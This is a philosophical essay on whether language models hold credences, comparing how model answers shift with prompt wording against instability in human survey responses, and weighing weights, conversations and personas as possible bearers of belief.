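A character is the person-like figure that a model plays, such as the helpful assistant that answers by default. In their account of role-play, Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the character from the system that produces its words. Keeling and Street (2026) go further and argue that characters can plausibly have beliefs of their own.

They begin with two people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, a game in which players act out invented characters. One plays a ruthless queen and the other a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen helps the other player predict what she will do. But the players' own beliefs and desires explain the same moves, as well as why a player sometimes stops acting to complain about the rules, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind of her own.

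Keeling and Street think that a model's character is different because it has no player with a coherent mind. Several copies or versions of a model may contribute to one conversation, and the underlying model seems to lack a unified psychology. Keeling and Street also reject the idea that the character exists only in the user's imagination, like the personality of Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. A model's character gives replies that can prove a prediction about its opinions wrong, whereas two people guessing at Wilson's opinions would have nothing to correct them.

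Keeling and Street's argument assumes an interpretationist account of belief, which they don't try to prove. It also needs a character with enough psychology to be worth interpreting. A model told only "You are a pirate" may not meet that requirement, if it produces pirate clichés that its training and the instruction fully explain. Keeling and Street consider a character that the weights could produce, but that no conversation has brought out, only a potential mind.

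This complicates the claim in their 2024 paper that credences would be in the weights. The two positions are compatible if the weights encode tendencies that become a character's beliefs only during a conversation. But the weights would then explain the credence without having it.

Beckmann and Butlin ask whether the same character can return in another conversation. They use "persona" only for a stable set of dispositions that one can recognise again. As evidence for such sets, they cite a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded their average internal numbers for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that the roles vary in a fairly limited number of ways, although it doesn't show that they fall into separate personas with clear boundaries.

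Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but edited the cached numbers for the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the helpful assistant persona. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original numbers and a language model every time with the edited ones. The result, which they treat as preliminary, suggests that a persona continues partly because the model draws on its internal record of its earlier replies.

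They then distinguish two ways of counting minds. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a particular persona is active. On the model-persona view, the mechanisms in the model that produce a persona form one mind, which can appear in many conversations at once. Someone who lost a long conversation and got the model to produce the same persona again might naturally say they had recovered an old companion.

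A jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its training, can change a character abruptly. Keeling and Street suggest that a new character may then have replaced the old one, whereas gradual drift is more like a person changing over a lifetime. Congdon considers a simpler case, telling a model to act as a villain, and takes it as a sign that the model's quasi-beliefs depend too much on context to be very useful. But if the villain is a different bearer of beliefs, its opposite opinions are not a change of mind.

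A model can play some roles without there being a separate holder of beliefs for each one. Beckmann and Butlin report that other researchers found that getting a model to play historical figures convincingly left its internal representations of truth largely intact. So a model playing Charles Darwin may still be the assistant persona underneath, with the assistant's degrees of belief.

### 0.8 in one conversation and 0.5 in another

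Suppose a user asks a model, "How likely is it that the new bridge will open by June?" and its answers average 0.8 over many runs. In fresh conversations the user asks, "What is the chance that the new bridge will be open by June?" and the answers average 0.5, again over many runs. Sampling variation doesn't explain the gap, and neither prompt contains any other information about the bridge.

If the weights are the bearer, the same bearer has produced two figures on the same evidence. The difference isn't a change of belief, because no training took place between the conversations. The weights might hold a single credence that at least one of the wordings distorts, a vague credence covering the range from 0.5 to 0.8, or no credence about the bridge at all. Testing more paraphrases would help to decide between these. If 48 out of 50 produced about 0.8, the answer of 0.5 would look like a distortion,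 but if the answers were spread evenly across the range, a single precise credence would be hard to defend.

If each conversation is a separate bearer, one has a credence of 0.8 that the bridge will open by June, and the other has a credence of 0.5. They disagree, but neither is inconsistent and neither has changed its mind. Suppose the first pays $80 for a ticket worth $100 if the bridge opens by June, and the second pays $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Each price is fair given the buyer's credence, but a company that owned both accounts would pay $130 and collect $100 whether or not the bridge opened by then. That $30 loss doesn't show that either conversation made a mistake.

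Two people who disagree usually have different evidence, whereas these conversations differ only in how the user worded the question. This difference matters most on Schwitzgebel's account. If the first conversation would have produced 0.5 under the other wording, its dispositions about the bridge are mixed, even though it produced only one answer. Someone who thinks each conversation holds its own degree of belief could reply that the conversation didn't exist until the user asked the question, so it could never have received a different one.

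That reply isn't available once a conversation is under way. A researcher could let a user and a model talk about something else, copy the conversation, and ask the question with a different wording in each copy. Both copies would share the conversation that came before the question, and neither would contain the other's answer. If the model answered 0.8 in one copy and 0.5 in the other, that would be evidence against a settled credence in that conversation.

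If the degree of belief belongs to a character, what the two answers show depends on whether the same character gave both. On Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view, a single assistant could have done so. They accept that this assistant might believe opposite things in two conversations if the users had told it different things, because its different experiences would explain the conflict. But that explanation doesn't apply to the bridge case, where the two users' questions contained the same information. The assistant would either be inconsistent or have no precise credence about the bridge.

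On the instance-persona view, the conversations contain two minds that disagree. On Keeling and Street's account, giving one number about a bridge may be too little behaviour to justify attributing any belief to a character.

The paraphrase might also have brought out a different character, perhaps a more cautious one. Since people could give that explanation whenever an answer changed, it needs a test. A researcher could ask about other bridges, elections and illnesses in both styles of wording. If the model were more cautious on all of them in the second style, a change of character would be a reasonable explanation. If only the answer about this bridge changed, it would be more reasonable to say that the same character had answered inconsistently.

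## The argument that prompt-dependence counts more heavily against models

Someone who puts the chance of the bridge opening by June at 80%, then says 50% when a friend words the question differently, has answered inconsistently. Most people would still assume that this person has some opinion about the bridge. Judging a model more harshly for the same two answers requires a reason, and an obvious one is that the person has a lasting state of mind behind both answers, while the model does not. In steps, the argument is:

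1. A credence is a state that explains its bearer's answers across varied circumstances.
2. A person has a continuing state that could do this, even when framing disturbs what they report.
3. A model has no operative state outside its context window.
4. So when a model's answers vary with the prompt, there is nothing left for its credence to be.

This is a reconstruction. The researchers discussed below defend or attack single steps, usually for other purposes.

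### What a credence has to explain

The first premise is close to the mentalist account of credence. Keeling and Street consider an argument of this form that models have credences. Some models can navigate a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left", and can then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain both abilities, but statistical patterns in language might too.

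The premise doesn't specify how varied the circumstances must be. If a credence had to explain a person's answers to every possible wording, people would have very few credences. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) makes a similar point about strict definitions of belief, many of which exclude "many real beliefs held by real people". A fair version of the premise would require a credence to explain most of the pattern in someone's answers and would allow for error.

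One could also reject the first premise for belief in general, though it seems reasonable for degrees of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses standards of correctness to distinguish beliefs from other states that represent the world. A belief that the bridge will open by June is mistaken if it opens in July, but a hope that it will open by June is not. On this account, a state that lasted a second and produced one answer might still be a belief. It is harder to see what would make it a belief of degree 0.8 and not 0.5, unless it also affected what the person or model would say or do in other circumstances.

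### Do people have the right kind of continuing state?

Political scientists have had a similar dispute about people. In a panel survey from 1980, Americans answered questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services, then answered them again six months later. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had argued in 1964, based on this kind of instability, that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on some fiercely contested issues. Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have stable attitudes, but vague survey questions measure them badly.

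The second premise matches Achen's position. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both his position and the opposing one. They propose that people hold many considerations, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and that these often conflict. Like Schwarz, they think people answer from whatever comes to mind, which depends partly on chance and partly on recent events or earlier questions. In their theory, people then average the considerations that come to mind or rely on a single one.

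One teacher in Zaller and Feldman's study emphatically favoured more government spending in May because schools needed the money. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. On their account, the teacher answered from different considerations each time, and needn't have had a change of mind or noticed any conflict.

A person's answers can change even when her store of considerations stays the same. Suppose 60% of a woman's considerations favour higher spending and 40% favour lower spending, and she always answers from the first one that comes to mind. If each is equally likely to come to mind, she will give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If an earlier question brings schools to mind, she will favour higher spending more often.

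Zaller and Feldman looked for such conflicts in interviews from 1987 in which people talked about three policy questions in their own words. Between 36% and 48% of those who described their thoughts just after answering showed some ambivalence, depending on the question, compared with roughly 75% of those who discussed the issue before answering. The interviewers' notes were often hard to classify, and some remarks counted as separate considerations may have been elaborations of one idea.

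If this account is right, people often keep a store of material from which they construct an attitude, rather than the attitude itself. If the second premise requires the continuing state to be a settled opinion, many people don't have one on many political questions. If it requires only a store of material, a model's weights may qualify too, since they also produce different answers depending on which material the question activates.

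The dilemma is less severe for questions of fact. Zaller and Feldman studied policy questions, which require people to weigh several concerns at once. Someone who knows that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* has little to weigh when asked who directed it. Zaller and Feldman also accept that some people, including many political activists, have consistent considerations on some issues. Some psychologists think that people often update a judgement as they learn, then store the result, although Zaller and Feldman knew of no evidence that people do this for policies.

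The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He claims that nobody has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires, and that the brain makes up thoughts and explanations for them as it goes along. If he is right, people have no credences in the mentalist sense either, so the lack of a suitable inner state can't count more heavily against models than against people.

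Even so, Chater thinks the brain builds each new thought from traces of earlier ones and tries to keep it coherent with them, much as a judge decides a case by consulting and reinterpreting earlier cases. A model in a fresh conversation has learned from vast amounts of text, but it can't consult the answers it gave in other conversations. This difference remains even if Chater is right that there are no stored beliefs.

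Not all psychologists accept Chater's picture. In a review of the book, Tristan Bekinschtein writes that he believes his memories form his desires and that unconscious biases make him who he is. His view is closer to the second premise, but he is stating a conviction, not giving evidence that a stored credence lies behind each answer.

### Do the weights leave something for the credence to be?

The third premise is true for a standard model without memory features, but it doesn't support the conclusion. The weights fall outside the operative state only because they don't change between conversations. But a person's general knowledge also hardly changes between Monday and Thursday, and under the second premise that knowledge counts in the person's favour. The argument needs the stronger claim that nothing outside the context window could be the model's credence.

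The weights are a serious candidate for a model's counterpart to what people carry between questions, since they last and shape every response. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) cites research by Meng and others finding that once a model has encoded a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, it consistently recalls and uses it across prompts. The paper also reports that larger models more often pass consistency checks on their answers to related questions.

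A defender of the argument can reply that the weights explain too much, since they account for an answer of 0.8 to one wording and 0.5 to another, just as a person's brain accounts for everything the person says. To find a credence about the bridge, one would need to find something more specific in the weights that helps explain the answers about it under different wordings.

Attempts to read a stable credence from a model's internal numbers have had mixed results. Besides the "factuality" direction that reversed during conversations, Lampinen and colleagues tried a method that looks for a truth-like direction without being told which answers are true. It usually beat chance with no earlier text, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic. We would expect these failures if there were no stable credence to find, but also if the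 methods were poor.

### Predicting answers from one number

Researchers can also look for a credence in a model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. The model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

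One prompt asked for a probability, two asked for a rating or a range, and 13 asked for a decision. For each decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log[P_j / (1 − P_j)] = α_j + β_j × log[z / (1 − z)]

where P_j is the probability of acting in response to prompt j, such as by testing the patient, and z is the model's supposed degree of belief. The constants α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and are the same for every case. Since β_j is positive, a higher z always makes the action more likely. The researchers estimated the constants from some cases, then used new cases to test whether the model's answers to some prompts could predict its answers to others.

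For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second number to the description of each case did not detectably improve them, which counts against the idea that the model needs a different "belief" for each kind of prompt.

Some prompts described equivalent decisions in different ways. One version might tell the model to act if the probability was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. A third penalised missing a real case four times as heavily as a false alarm. An agent that maximises its expected score should use the same probability threshold in all three. Weaker models did not, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet. These framing effects were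 largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate.

A framing effect of this kind can change a model's decision without changing its credence. Suppose a model acts on a credence of at least 20% when the prompt states a threshold, but requires at least 35% when the prompt offers a bet. If its credence is 30% in both cases, it will act in the first and not in the second.

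The test has a weakness as evidence about paraphrases. Each prompt has its own α_j, so a prompt that made the model more willing to act in every case would hardly affect the predictions. Smolin and Wilder partly address this by fitting shared constants to two of the three framings and predicting decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variance. But their 16 prompts mostly ask for different things, and they didn't test many paraphrases of the same request for a probability. They also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the predictions and still deny that the model believes anything.

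The results do count against the fourth step of the argument. At least in these three areas, the differences between prompts don't fully explain a capable model's answers. Part of the remaining explanation is the evidence in the case description, which every prompt repeats, and the rest must be how the model's weights respond to that evidence.

### Unstable, imprecise or absent?

If a model tends to answer 0.8 to some paraphrases and 0.5 to others, one could say that its credence is unstable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, explain how stability differs from strength. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile. Adapting a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, they define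 the stability of a believed claim P as

stability(P) = share of other claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t

where x runs over the claims the model doesn't reject, Pr(P | x) is its confidence in P given x, and t is the lowest confidence that counts as belief.

Dies and colleagues estimated these figures for 12 models by training probes on the models' internal numbers. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a model's belief accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

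So a belief can be easy to shift and still be a belief. But this kind of stability concerns what happens to a belief when another claim is considered, and a paraphrase doesn't add a claim. "Unstable" also suggests change over time, which may fit an answer that shifts during a conversation but not different answers from the same weights in two new conversations.

An imprecise credence, like the vague one suggested earlier for the bridge, fits some cases better. Zaller and Feldman similarly describe most opinions as having "both a central tendency and a variance". But if a model's answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, we would learn almost nothing about what it thinks by calling its credence imprecise.

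One way to tell an imprecise credence from no credence at all is to compare how much a model's answers vary with the claim and with the wording. Suppose a researcher asks a model about 50 claims in 20 wordings each. If the standard deviation of its answers is 0.25 between claims and 0.05 between wordings, and the two effects add up, the claims account for 96% of the variance (0.25² / (0.25² + 0.05²)). A slightly imprecise credence would then explain the answers well. If the two figures were swapped, the claims would account for only 4%, and there would be little reason to attribute credences about them to the model.

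Someone whose answers are highly consistent overall might still lack a credence about some claims, because their answers about those claims could be erratic. Testing for consistency across wordings would also work for people, if researchers could stop them from remembering earlier wordings. The test doesn't require a state that changes between questions, so a person and a model with the same pattern of answers would get the same result.

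### Keeping a correction

The argument is more persuasive if it is based on whether corrections last. A woman who notices that she has said both 80% and 50% can think again, settle on 70%, and give that figure the next time someone asks. A model can do the same within a conversation, where the correction stays in the text. But each new conversation starts without the correction, so the inconsistency will return until someone changes the model's weights or adds text to the context.

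This difference is real even if people construct their attitudes when asked. If the woman builds her answers from considerations, her memory of comparing the two wordings can become one of those considerations. In Chater's comparison with a judge, the correction is a new precedent for the judge to consult.

Saved memories narrow the gap. An assistant might store a note that the user and the model compared two wordings and settled on 70%, and the software could add this note to later conversations. The correction would then last if the software retrieved the note for either wording. But the model's weights would not change, so another user's assistant would still give the original answers.

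Further training can put the correction into the weights. According to *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, a successful update should change the beliefs that follow from the corrected one and leave unrelated beliefs alone. If training lowered a model's estimate of the probability that the bridge will open by June, it should also lower the model's estimate of the probability that the ferry, due to close on the day the bridge opens, will have closed by then. It shouldn't affect the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower.

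In current products, the company decides whether to train a model on a correction, whereas the woman keeps hers without anyone's help. This difference matters to whether she manages her own beliefs better than a model does, but it matters less to whether she has beliefs at all. The forgetful man in the earlier example can't keep a correction either, but he can still have a credence about an election, so keeping corrections isn't necessary for having a credence.

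Many people also don't correct their inconsistent answers. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people, most of the time, have "no need to reconcile or even to recognize their contradictory reactions". The teacher who wanted more spending in May and less in June kept their memory throughout the month but didn't reconcile the two answers. Survey respondents who see only one version of a question have no chance to notice a conflict.

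Thinking more about an issue before answering doesn't consistently make people's answers more reliable. Zaller and Feldman expected that discussing an issue first would help, because people would draw on more considerations. The data didn't confirm this, and the extra thought seemed to disrupt the answers of people who knew less about politics. Zaller and Feldman suggest that the discussion brought an unrepresentative set of ideas to mind, though they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

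The comparison therefore depends more on what people could do than on what they usually do. It also assumes that when people reconcile two conflicting answers, the result lasts. People remembered few of their exact survey answers after four months, though they may remember a conflict they worked through better than a number they once chose. Researchers could test this by having people reconcile their answers to two versions of a framing problem, then showing them only one version months later.

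### Which bearers the argument affects

If the weights are what would hold a model's credences, the argument doesn't show that they hold none. Variation across paraphrases counts against a precise credence about the claim in question, as it would for a person whose answers varied as much. But a correction made in conversation never changes the weights, so their conflicting answers are harder to excuse as a passing lapse. That may count against calling the weights rational, but it doesn't count against saying they have beliefs.

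If each conversation is a bearer, even that extra point no longer applies. A conversation can keep a correction until it ends, and its failure to pass the correction on to other conversations is no more a defect than one person's failure to change another's mind.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that conversations do differ in this way. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several pieces of reasoning about each case without stating a probability, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers given after other pieces of reasoning helped predict a particular answer, but answers given after the same piece generally predicted it better. The weights seem to support a range of opinions about a case, which the text of a particular conversation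 narrows.

The argument is strongest against a character that supposedly returns in many conversations, such as a company's standard assistant. People who treat this assistant as one continuing individual would expect it to keep a correction it had accepted the day before, but it can't without saved notes or further training. If the assistant and a person had both compared the two wordings and settled on a figure, conflicting answers from the assistant would therefore be weaker evidence of a lasting opinion than the same answers from the person. If neither had ever noticed the conflict, this difference would not yet have affected their answers.

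## The argument that prompt-dependence counts less heavily against models

If an assistant can't carry a correction from one conversation to the next, one could conclude that its answers in the two conversations never had to agree. The same limitation may also make it look unreliable. Three separate arguments support the more lenient view, and all of them are reconstructions based mostly on work about people.

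### Two conversations, two subjects

It is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its negation, but not for two agents to disagree about the claim. Hedden, in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, starts from this contrast and considers cases where it is unclear whether there is one agent or several. Two fresh conversations with a model could be such a case. If each conversation is a separate holder of credences, a model that gives the bridge a probability of 0.8 in one and 0.5 in the other hasn't contradicted itself. A person who gives the same two answers seems to have no such excuse, because they are one continuing individual.

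Philosophers who accept time-slice rationality would question that difference. A time-slice is a person at one moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that for judging rationality, two slices of the same person are related in much the same way as slices of two different people. On this view, what someone ought to believe now depends on their present state of mind, and their past beliefs matter only if they have left traces in it, such as memories. What someone thinks they believed last year, or will believe next year, gets no special weight over what they think other people believe. Podgorski (2016) names Sarah Moss as another philosopher sympathetic to this project.

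On this view, if a woman says 80% on Monday and 50% on Thursday, the difference between her credences doesn't itself break any rule. The same defense covers a model's differing answers in the two conversations, so the contrast between people and models disappears.

An example from Hedden also weakens the excuse. A physicist, Fickle Frank, changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference in Frankfurt who defend an equally wide range of views do not. Hedden attributes this to the physicists having different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. Hedden relies on Uniqueness, the principle that a given body of evidence makes only one state of opinion rational, so the physicists would also have to agree if they shared all their evidence. If Uniqueness is true and both conversations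 have the same evidence about the bridge, at least one of the two credences is wrong, however many subjects there are.

Many philosophers reject Uniqueness and think the same evidence can permit several opinions. Someone who combined this view with time-slice rationality could excuse the model's answers in both conversations, but would have trouble explaining what is wrong with Frank. Hedden prefers to say that people should have an imprecise credence when the evidence doesn't determine one number. If the evidence about the bridge supports anything from 0.5 to 0.8, the model should report that range in both conversations, and it goes beyond the evidence by picking a single figure in each.

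Podgorski, in contrast to Hedden, holds that the rules of rationality concern processes that unfold over time. Such rules could apply to a model's reasoning within a conversation. They would apply less across two fresh conversations, because no reasoning process connects them.

One advantage of Hedden's approach is that we can judge beliefs without first deciding how many subjects there are. He imagines a machine that destroys a woman in New York and creates two exact duplicates of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original, but we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence. If a researcher copies a conversation and continues each copy separately, we can judge the answers in the same way without deciding whether the copies are one mind.

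Memory may still distinguish people from models. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern think that credences should fit together whenever their holders, whether different people or one person at different times, share a goal and can coordinate. For example, three scientists who work down the hall from each other on the structure of the same molecules should reconcile their opinions, but two mathematicians interested in the same problem aren't irrational for failing to do so if the Cold War keeps them from communicating. Memory and intention usually let a person coordinate over time, though Easwaran and Stern make an exception for people whose memory or planning is impaired.

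Fresh conversations resemble the two mathematicians because no message can pass between them. On this account, their disagreement isn't a failure of rationality, while a woman who remembers on Thursday what she said on Monday has two answers to reconcile. This is the best reason for holding models to a lower standard of consistency, but it applies less widely than it seems to. People often forget their earlier answers, as the German survey showed. Conversations can also agree without exchanging messages, because they run on the same weights. If training had made the model treat both wordings alike, both conversations would have given the same figure.

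Excusing an inconsistency between a model's answers also doesn't show that the model has a belief. If each conversation is a separate subject, two conversations give us only one answer from each subject, which is less evidence for attributing a credence to either.

### The wording as evidence

Hedden also imagines a demon who gives someone very different experiences from one moment to the next and erases their memory of the changes. He thinks this person should have very different beliefs at each moment, and that this would be "bizarre and unfortunate" but not irrational. A model in a fresh conversation is in a similar position, because the prompt may be its only evidence about who is asking and why. Two prompts about the same bridge could justify different credences if their wording gives clues about what the asker knows.

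Compare these two questions:

- "How likely is it that the new bridge will open by June?"
- "How likely is it that the new bridge will be delayed beyond June?"

The bridge will either open by June or be delayed, so a credence of 0.8 in its opening should go with a credence of 0.2 in a delay. But people who have heard about problems at the site may be more inclined to ask about a delay. Suppose that 900 people each ask about a different bridge, with these invented figures:

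| Outcome | Ask about opening | Ask about delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge opens by June | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Bridge is delayed | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Before reading the question, a model that knew these figures should have a credence of 600/900, or 0.67, that the bridge will open by June. After reading a question about opening, its credence should be 400/500, or 0.8. After reading a question about delay, it should be 200/400, or 0.5. This is Bayes' rule:

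P(opens | wording) = P(wording | opens) × P(opens) / P(wording)

The model would therefore give an 80% chance of opening in one conversation and a 50% chance of a delay in the other. It has followed the rules exactly, even though the two answers add up to 130% and so look like a violation of probabilism.

The same defence is available for people. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can infer something about its past from the description.

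Prompt-dependence still counts less heavily against the model than against a person if the model has less other evidence. In the example, a question about opening doubles the odds that the bridge will open by June, and a question about delay halves them. Suppose a woman drives past the site every day and is already 95% confident that the bridge will open by then. If she takes the wording into account in the same way, her confidence becomes 97% after the first question and 90% after the second. Her answers differ by 7 points, compared with 30 for the model, so a 30-point gap would be unreasonable for her even though it is reasonable for the model.

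This advantage depends on the subject. A model has far more evidence about who directed *Fight Club* than about a local bridge, so the wording of a question about the film should barely affect its confidence in the answer.

Du and colleagues' experiment, which expressed false claims in 19 ways, partly fits this account. Models were less easily persuaded when a claim was presented as someone else's belief, such as a professor's. This is reasonable, since reporting a belief isn't vouching for it. Formal language was more persuasive, as in "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." Formal prose may come from carefully edited sources more often than casual prose, but a model that knows the capital is Paris should give this clue almost no weight. The prompts also assert false claims rather than ask questions, so they are only indirect evidence about how models respond to equivalent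 wordings of a question.

The defence fails when the wording carries no relevant clue. People who ask "How likely is it that the new bridge will open by June?" presumably know nothing different from people who ask "What is the chance that the new bridge will be open by June?" The order of answer options is an even clearer case. Suppose a model must choose between "opens by June" and "delayed", and a computer decides at random which option comes first. Each order is then equally common whether or not the bridge is delayed, so Bayes' rule gives 0.67 for both orders. The order is therefore not evidence, and the defence can't explain why the model's credence would depend on it.

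People show order effects too, as when older respondents favoured the last option they heard. But a model has every option in its context window, so limited memory can't explain its order effects.

Researchers could test whether a model is treating the wording of a question as evidence about the asker by telling it that a coin toss decided which of two versions it received. If the model understands and accepts this, it can no longer infer anything about the asker from the wording, and its answers to the two versions should become consistent. If they still conflict, the wording must be affecting them in some other way. The same test would work with people.

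### How much of the state a prompt replaces

A reworded question makes little difference to most of a person's state. Her memories, mood and surroundings stay almost the same. In a fresh conversation, the question may be nearly all the text there is, so a new prompt can replace most of what is able to vary in the model. A table that moves an inch after a light tap is less stable than one that moves an inch after a hard push. By the same reasoning, an equal change in their answers would show less fragility in the model than in the person. As a rough formula,

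fragility = change in answer / share of the operative state that changed

Suppose both answers change by 0.3, but the new wording replaces 60% of the model's operative state and only 2% of the woman's. Dividing the change in each answer by the share of state replaced gives a score of 0.5 for the model and 15 for the woman.

Those percentages are invented, and there is no obvious way to measure the woman's. For a model, one could count the words that change, but their share depends heavily on how much other text the model receives. The question "How likely is it that the new bridge will open by June?" has 12 words, and nine of them also appear in the version that begins "What is the chance". With no other text, this paraphrase changes only about a quarter of the words, and the share is much smaller if the company also places thousands of words of instructions before the question.

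Now suppose the question comes after an 80,000-word report on the bridge, and a researcher changes one word of the report from "likely" to "probable". If the model's answer still changes from 0.8 to 0.5, replacing about one 80,000th of the text has changed the answer by 0.3, for a fragility of about 24,000. Anyone who uses this argument to excuse the model in a short conversation also has to accept that it counts heavily against the model in a long one.

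Counting words is a crude measure, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a question. Counting only changes relevant to the answer would make more sense. But a paraphrase with no useful clue changes nothing relevant in either the person or the model, so the model would lose its advantage.

Another problem is that the argument treats general knowledge differently in the two cases. It excludes the model's weights, which a new prompt doesn't change, because they aren't part of the operative state. Yet it counts the woman's lasting knowledge as part of what a new question leaves unchanged. A fair comparison would include general knowledge in both cases or in neither. If the weights are included, a new prompt changes only a small part of the model too. If the woman's lasting knowledge is excluded instead, a new question changes a larger share of her state, since it may replace several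 of the few items in her working memory. Her mood, bodily state and memories of recent events would still be largely the same, so some difference might remain, but it would be smaller than the argument implies.

The argument also depends on where a model's credences are. Keeling and Street presume that if models have credences, the weights encode them. If so, a new prompt doesn't disturb the credence, and the size of the change to the context can't excuse conflicting answers. If each conversation has its own credence, a new conversation has no earlier credence for the prompt to disturb. The argument works best for a conversation already under way, but a reworded question usually changes only a small part of that conversation's text.

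### Credences that could fit any answers

If we accept the first two defences without limits, no pair of answers from separate conversations could count as inconsistent. Whenever a model answers two wordings of a question differently, a defender can say that there were two subjects or that the wordings gave it different evidence.

Bayes' rule does little to prevent this. Suppose there are only two wordings, which produce credences r1 and r2. Let p be the credence before the model knows which wording the asker will use, and let q be the probability of the first wording. The credences fit together if

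p = q × r1 + (1 − q) × r2

In the table of 900 people, q is 5/9 and the equation gives 0.67, as it should. But for any two different answers with p between them, some value of q satisfies the equation. Even a model that answered 0.99 to one wording and 0.01 to the other would pass if p and q were both 0.5. For this to be a real test, someone would have to find out how people word their questions and what each wording reveals about the facts. Otherwise the defender can choose whatever figures make the answers fit.

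A credence that lasts only one reply would also be little use for guiding action. Hedden himself accepts that someone whose attitudes fluctuated wildly couldn't reason and plan well enough to achieve their goals. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) goes further and argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule that applies over time, requiring people to fill in the details of their partial plans.

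For example, a family might decide in March to move house over the new bridge in July, and later need to book a van and choose a route. If the assistant's estimate changed every time they described the move differently, they couldn't base a plan on it. They could write down the first estimate and keep using it, but then the plan would stay consistent only because of their note.

Short-lived credences can't predict much either. Smolin and Wilder used capable models' answers to some prompts to predict the same models' answers to others, and the results were good evidence that something like a credence lay behind both. If every answer came from a separate subject with its own opinion, this success would need another explanation, the obvious one being that the subjects share the same weights. But then the weights start to look like the real bearer of the credence, and we can no longer excuse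 differences between answers by saying they came from different subjects.

### A certain loss across two conversations

Suppose a user lets an assistant trade tickets that pay $100 if the bridge opens by June. In one conversation, the wording leads the assistant to a credence of 0.8 that it will, so the assistant values a ticket at $80 and buys one for $75. In a second conversation, a different wording leads to a credence of 0.5, so the assistant values a ticket at $50 and sells one for $55, which commits the user to paying the buyer $100 if the bridge opens in time. Each trade has an expected profit of $5 given the credence behind it, but together they lose $20 whether or not the bridge opens in time.

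| Trade | Bridge opens by June | Bridge is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation buys a ticket for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Second conversation sells a ticket for $55 | −$45 | +$55 |
| User's total | −$20 | −$20 |

Hedden discusses a similar case, in which one person accepts bets at different times, and compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The trades have this structure if the model aims to increase the user's money in both conversations. By the model's credence in either conversation, the trade in that conversation gains $5 on average and the other trade loses $25. Each trade therefore looks worth making whatever happens in the other conversation, but by either credence, making neither trade is better than making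 both. Hedden thinks that neither prisoner need be irrational, and that the same is true of one person's earlier and later selves.

This way of treating bets over time has a precedent in David Christensen's example, which Easwaran and Stern discuss. Christensen thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookie offers each of them a bet that seems fair to that person, and together the couple lose $1 whatever the weather. *Should we agree?* (2022) cites earlier work showing that whenever two members of a group have different credences in a claim, there are bets that each should accept but that together leave the group poorer.

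Christensen saw nothing irrational in a couple disagreeing about the weather, so he concluded that a guaranteed loss from bets made at different times doesn't prove irrationality either. Rowbottom replied that a couple with a joint bank account should talk to each other before they bet. Easwaran and Stern agree that the couple should coordinate when their credences affect something they are trying to do together, such as shopping for dinner. If he buys food for a roast by the fire and she buys food for a picnic, they will waste money whatever the weather.

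In the bridge example, the user bears the loss. The model has no money, and neither conversation loses any. If the company were trading with its own money, it would bear the loss instead. If the conversations belonged to two unrelated users, neither user would be certain to lose. The buyer would gain $25 or lose $75, and the seller would lose $45 or gain $55. Only their combined money would be certain to fall, by $20.

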